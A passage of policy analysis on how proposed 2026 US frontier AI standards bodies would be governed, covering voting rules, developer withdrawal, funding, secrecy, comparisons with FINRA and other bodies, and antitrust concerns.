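**AI changes too quickly for the older bodies' timetables to be a good model.** The FSC's full membership normally meets every three years. An AI body that revised its tests quarterly would go through 12 versions between meetings. Its chambers could elect the board and decide what level of risk is acceptable, while technical staff handle changes to individual tests. The Kimberley case is a stronger warning for AI than for diamonds because a definition of dangerous behaviour could become outdated within months.

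Withdrawal would be more serious for an AI body because there are few frontier developers. If six developers funded the body equally and one left, it would lose 17 per cent of its fees and access to that developer's models, whereas the Accord would lose 0.5 per cent of its fees if one of 200 equal payers left. The World Anti-Doping Agency, which has many more payers than six, has kept operating without the American dues.

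The Accord also differed from an AI board because its brands voted for inspections of factories that other companies owned, while AI developers would be voting on tests of their own products. The brands could stop buying from factories that refused repairs. A closer AI equivalent would be a contract between large customers, such as banks, hospitals and government agencies, and groups representing the public. The customers would pay for testing and refuse models that failed. This could work for models that companies sell, but would not cover a dangerous model that a developer used only internally.

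Secrecy also limits the comparison. The Accord published inspection reports for individual factories, so a worker or journalist could check whether a blocked staircase had been cleared. An AI evaluator cannot safely publish every prompt that helped a model design a weapon. It could still publish the type of fault, its severity and the developer's deadline for fixing it, and let a second evaluator confirm the repair.

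The EITI's original method is another partial answer. Companies reported what they had paid, governments reported what they had received, and an independent administrator compared the two. If a company reported $100 million and the government $90 million, someone had to explain the gap. An AI body could ask a developer and an outside evaluator to submit their results before either saw the other's. It could publish large differences even if the tests stayed secret. The comparison would still miss any danger both had overlooked.

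## How would the proposed US frontier AI standards bodies be governed?

Public accounts of the main US proposals of 2026 do not include a decision rule. Demis Hassabis called for a board with an independent majority and mostly industry funding, but did not specify how many votes it would need to adopt a test. Reports on a White House draft and on the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI do not specify this either. It is therefore unclear whether one developer could block a test. A developer that lost a vote might withhold its model or its money, so the terms for access and funding matter too.

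### From a federal regulator to an industry plan

The idea of an AI regulator modelled on FINRA is slightly older than Hassabis's essay. A contributor to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, proposed a federally supervised version in April 2026, and Google adopted the structure in a policy framework in June.

That month the US government gave developers a reason to want settled rules. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. OpenAI hoped to avoid the same treatment and agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted.

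In his 14 July essay, Hassabis proposed that developers at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body would also set the benchmarks for which models count as frontier, and could coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger were serious enough.

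"Up to 30 days" sets only a maximum, so a developer that handed over its model two days before release would comply. A compulsory version would also need a minimum.

The proposal was popular with other technology executives. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella as a supporter and reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI and has generally opposed regulating technology, preferred it to direct government regulation.

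Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering something similar. *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* (Eastland and Cook) describes a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, but Trump had not yet reviewed it. It would have given Wall Street firms a larger role in setting safety standards alongside the AI companies. These firms worry about AI-assisted cyberattacks, and since banks would be among the victims, they might have voted for stricter tests than developers wanted.

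Officials later circulated a draft executive order inside the administration, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Stan says the order stalled because it lacked support within the administration, while 李 reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the plan. Both explanations may be right, since public opposition from two powerful executives could have weakened support for the draft among officials. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more.

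The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were already talking when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on 12 September for developers to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later, and details of the Standards Authority emerged on 24 September.

The Authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, define how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and certify auditors. According to 李, the plan's working group had not decided whether the Authority should run tests itself or how it would divide that work with CAISI, the government's testing centre. Some members thought CAISI had too few resources for the job.

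The group had also discussed candidates for the top posts, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice for a leadership role and Beth Barnes, the head of METR, as a scientific adviser. Some of the candidates had not yet been approached. If Barnes became an adviser while still running METR, she would have to stay out of decisions about certifying METR or its competitors.

It is unclear whether the companies had launched the Authority by December 2026. They had hoped to do so by early 2027.

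### What the proposals leave open

The table also includes the White House accord, a voluntary pledge that six companies signed in September. "Not reported" means that press accounts do not cover a point, though the unpublished plans may address it.

| | Hassabis's body | White House draft | Standards Authority | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision rule | Not stated | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported for any joint standards |
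| Seats | Independent majority, plus industry, government and open-source seats. Numbers not stated | Not reported | Not reported | No common board |
| Funding | Mostly industry. Shares and length of commitment not stated | Not reported | Not reported | Each company hires its own auditor |
| Model access | Voluntary at first, up to 30 days before release. Compulsory later | Not reported | Outside tests before release. Terms not reported | Not reported |
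| Enforcement | None at first. Later, no US deployment without a pass | Would report to the SEC. Powers not reported | Not reported | No penalties. A committee of each company's board reviews compliance |

As of July 2026, it was unclear what the White House's regulator would test, who would fund it and what role the SEC would have in overseeing AI companies (Claims Journal, 2026).

Even Hassabis's proposal, the most detailed of the four, does not specify who would choose the independent directors. Axios reports that Hassabis had in mind winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and other experts with strong credentials, but such people can have financial ties to developers. The proposal reserves no seats for civil society, although a member of a public interest group could presumably fill an independent seat.

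### How independent is FINRA?

FINRA is independent of the brokerage firms it regulates partly because public representatives must outnumber industry representatives on its board. The firms fund FINRA, but the SEC can approve, rewrite or veto its rules (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

FINRA can also investigate its members, fine them and expel them from the market. According to Cato Institute (2026), membership is practically indispensable for most brokers, so a firm that dislikes a decision cannot simply leave the way a developer could leave the Standards Authority.

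Kahn points out that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. This may explain why the White House considered putting an AI regulator under a financial markets agency.

Critics of FINRA think these safeguards have not made it tough enough. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring brokerage firms over the investors it is supposed to protect. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. The same could happen in AI. If a developer stood to gain $50 million by releasing a model early and the fine for skipping a test were $5 million, it would profit from skipping the test even if the regulator caught every offence.

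There is also some evidence of FINRA not using its powers. It gained the right to label high-risk brokerage firms "restricted" as a warning to investors, but in the first year it labeled none, although SLCG Economic Consulting thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG advises law firms in securities disputes and worked from public records, so its count is open to challenge. One year is also a short time to judge a new power.

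Other critics object to how much power such private bodies have. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) mentions an earlier article in the same publication that called for abolishing FINRA and similar bodies as opaque and unaccountable. The SEC has taken more control of FINRA over time, which the Cato Institute considers partly justified given FINRA's power to punish. More SEC control may reduce the industry's influence, but it also leaves FINRA more exposed to changes of government.

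### What happens if one developer refuses?

Suppose a body on Hassabis's model has 11 directors: six independent experts, three developer representatives, one government official and one open-source representative. The numbers are invented. The board votes on whether developers must submit each model at least 30 days before release. All the directors except the developer representatives support the rule. If it fails, each developer can continue to choose how far ahead of release to submit its models.

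| Rule | One developer votes no | All three vote no | Smallest group of developers and allies that can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Fails | Fails | Any one developer |
| Two thirds (8 votes) | Passes 10 to 1 | Passes 8 to 3 | Three developers and one ally |
| Simple majority (6 votes) | Passes 10 to 1 | Passes 8 to 3 | Three developers and three allies, including an independent |

The six independent experts can pass the proposal on their own only under a simple majority rule. Under a two-thirds rule, they need two more votes. Under unanimity, they need every vote, so a developer can veto the proposal despite their majority, and such a veto tends to keep a standard close to the default.

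The Council on Foreign Relations article warns of "composition drift", in which changing conflicts of interest among public representatives pull a board away from public priorities. If one of the six experts began voting with the developers, the proposal would get seven votes, enough for a simple majority but one short of two-thirds.

The Standards Authority would have fewer voting rules to choose from if its three founders were the only voters. A two-thirds majority would require two votes, the same as a simple majority, so the founders would have to choose between giving each of them a veto and letting any two outvote the third.

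While participation is voluntary, a developer that is outvoted can refuse to submit its next model for testing. Competitors that still submit theirs, and lose a month to testing, may soon refuse too. A voluntary body with majority voting could then end up doing no more testing than its least willing developer would have accepted under a unanimity rule.

If the tests were compulsory, a developer that refused to submit a model would lose the US market. Developers would have more reason to fight a rule before it took effect, by lobbying directors before they vote or, under a system like FINRA's, by asking the SEC to reject the rule afterwards.

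A developer could also stop paying. If one of three equal funders left, the body would lose a third of its income. Losing access to that developer's models could cause problems sooner, because the body would be unable to test the developer's next release.

### Who should pay, and who should take part?

In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy propose that each agreement with a developer combine several years of funding with access to its models, including those it uses only internally. This would make it harder for the developer to use money or access as a threat, because it could not quietly withdraw either. It could still refuse to sign or renew. Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser.

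They would also divide the work among separate organisations. Developers would fund shared testing tools through a body such as MLCommons, but would not fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested". Research and civil society organisations, such as RAND and the Center for Democracy and Technology, would carry out the evaluations.

Under this design, a developer could withdraw its money for testing tools without stopping work on the definitions. But Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy do not say who would supply the "neutral" money. If it came from the government, a new administration could cut it. They do not propose a voting rule either, although a deadlock over the definitions would leave the evaluators without an agreed standard to test against.

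The article also deals with secrecy, for which FINRA offers little guidance. A body with access to every developer's unreleased models would attract spies, and some of its findings could help an attacker. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose publishing ratings, giving findings to developers in confidence and classifying details of dangerous capabilities. Intelligence officials could help improve the tests but would not write them. The charter would need to specify which directors could see the classified material, because a civil society member without clearance could have a vote without being able to see the evidence.

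Proponents want to reserve seats for allied governments and public interest organisations, partly because other countries would hesitate to accept standards from an industry-funded American body.

Wheeler reached a similar conclusion about participation two weeks before Hassabis's essay. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) responds to AI executives' call for common standards at the G7 summit in June. Wheeler argues that governments and civil society should help write the standards, and that governments should oversee the process and make the results enforceable. Wheeler cites the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. The Task Force does not police individual banks, but its standards have force because countries that do not comply risk being blacklisted in financial markets.

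Wheeler's standards would also cover more than safety. They could, for example, require developers to give competitors access to computing power and to undergo audits of their market conduct. A broader agenda gives members more chances to trade concessions, but also more to disagree about. Under a unanimity rule, a dispute over computing power could delay a test for biological weapons risks if members insisted on settling both together.

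Leaders of AI developers have suggested other arrangements. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Amodei wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block a dangerous model from its first day. Altman prefers a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models and markets to encourage compliance. Amodei's agency could act without a developer's consent, so it deals most directly with a refusal. But it would need an act of Congress, whereas the Standards Authority could start without one.

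Yoshua Bengio, who helped to write the EU's Code of Practice, accepted the practical case for voluntary tests at first but wanted a precise plan for making them compulsory. Hassabis's condition for making them compulsory is that they first prove effective, but he set no deadline and didn't say who would decide. If the board had to agree unanimously that the tests were ready, one developer could keep them voluntary indefinitely.

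Supporters of a private body argue that it could keep up with AI better than federal rulemaking, which may take years. That depends on its charter, because a body that gives every developer a veto may never adopt a rule.

### Can competitors legally agree?

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez supports guardrails but objects to a few companies deciding who writes them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

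The plans for the Standards Authority give some grounds for that concern. Its first round of evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many open-source developers, but its standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Because the membership terms are undecided, these developers might have no vote on those standards. Hassabis proposes exempting weaker models, which would spare most start-ups the cost of testing, but a growing company would still have to follow rules written by its larger competitors.

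Amodei called for a slower pace of development, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the call. In response, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, the Associated Press reported, alleging that the leaders' public statements amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman thought the companies could start safety work without one.

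The suit is about slowing development, so it does not directly address whether competitors may share a testing body. But testing and slowing development are hard to separate, because a compulsory 30-day test delays every release and Hassabis's body could coordinate a slowdown. A decision by an independent majority under federal oversight would look less like a deal between rivals than a unanimous vote of three developers would, though that difference might not matter in court. A developer reluctant to join could also cite the legal risk as a respectable reason to stay out.

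### The accord without a common body

The White House accord avoids some of these problems because each company mainly supervises itself. Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page document there on 29 September, and Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members.

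The accord has no penalties and no duty to inform the public, according to Wprost's *„Unites States”. Wpadka w porozumieniu Trumpa o superinteligencji*. It also had no deadlines until a meeting with officials on 3 December, which set deadlines of the end of December for hiring auditors and the end of January for minimum internal standards. CNA reports that the companies also agreed to form internal teams and to announce, by 31 December, a process for checking that their models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. They "will aim" to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027.

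No signatory to the accord can veto another's controls, so one company's refusal would not stop the other five from hiring auditors. But one company could require a month of testing and another a day, and both could pass their own audits. A public regulator could compare the results if it saw them, but the accord does not require the companies to publish them. The directors on each committee also have duties to their own company, whose profits may depend on an early release.

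The signatories, which do not include Microsoft or Amazon, have promised to meet regularly to develop common standards. The group is broader than the one planning the Standards Authority because it includes Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives had opposed the White House draft. If the group makes decisions by unanimity, either company could block a common test from the standards and keep using its own.

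The accord mentions possible future "laws or regulations" but does not specify what would trigger them. Sacks treated the signing as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei called it only "a start". A company that expects no law risks little by waiting in the talks on common standards.
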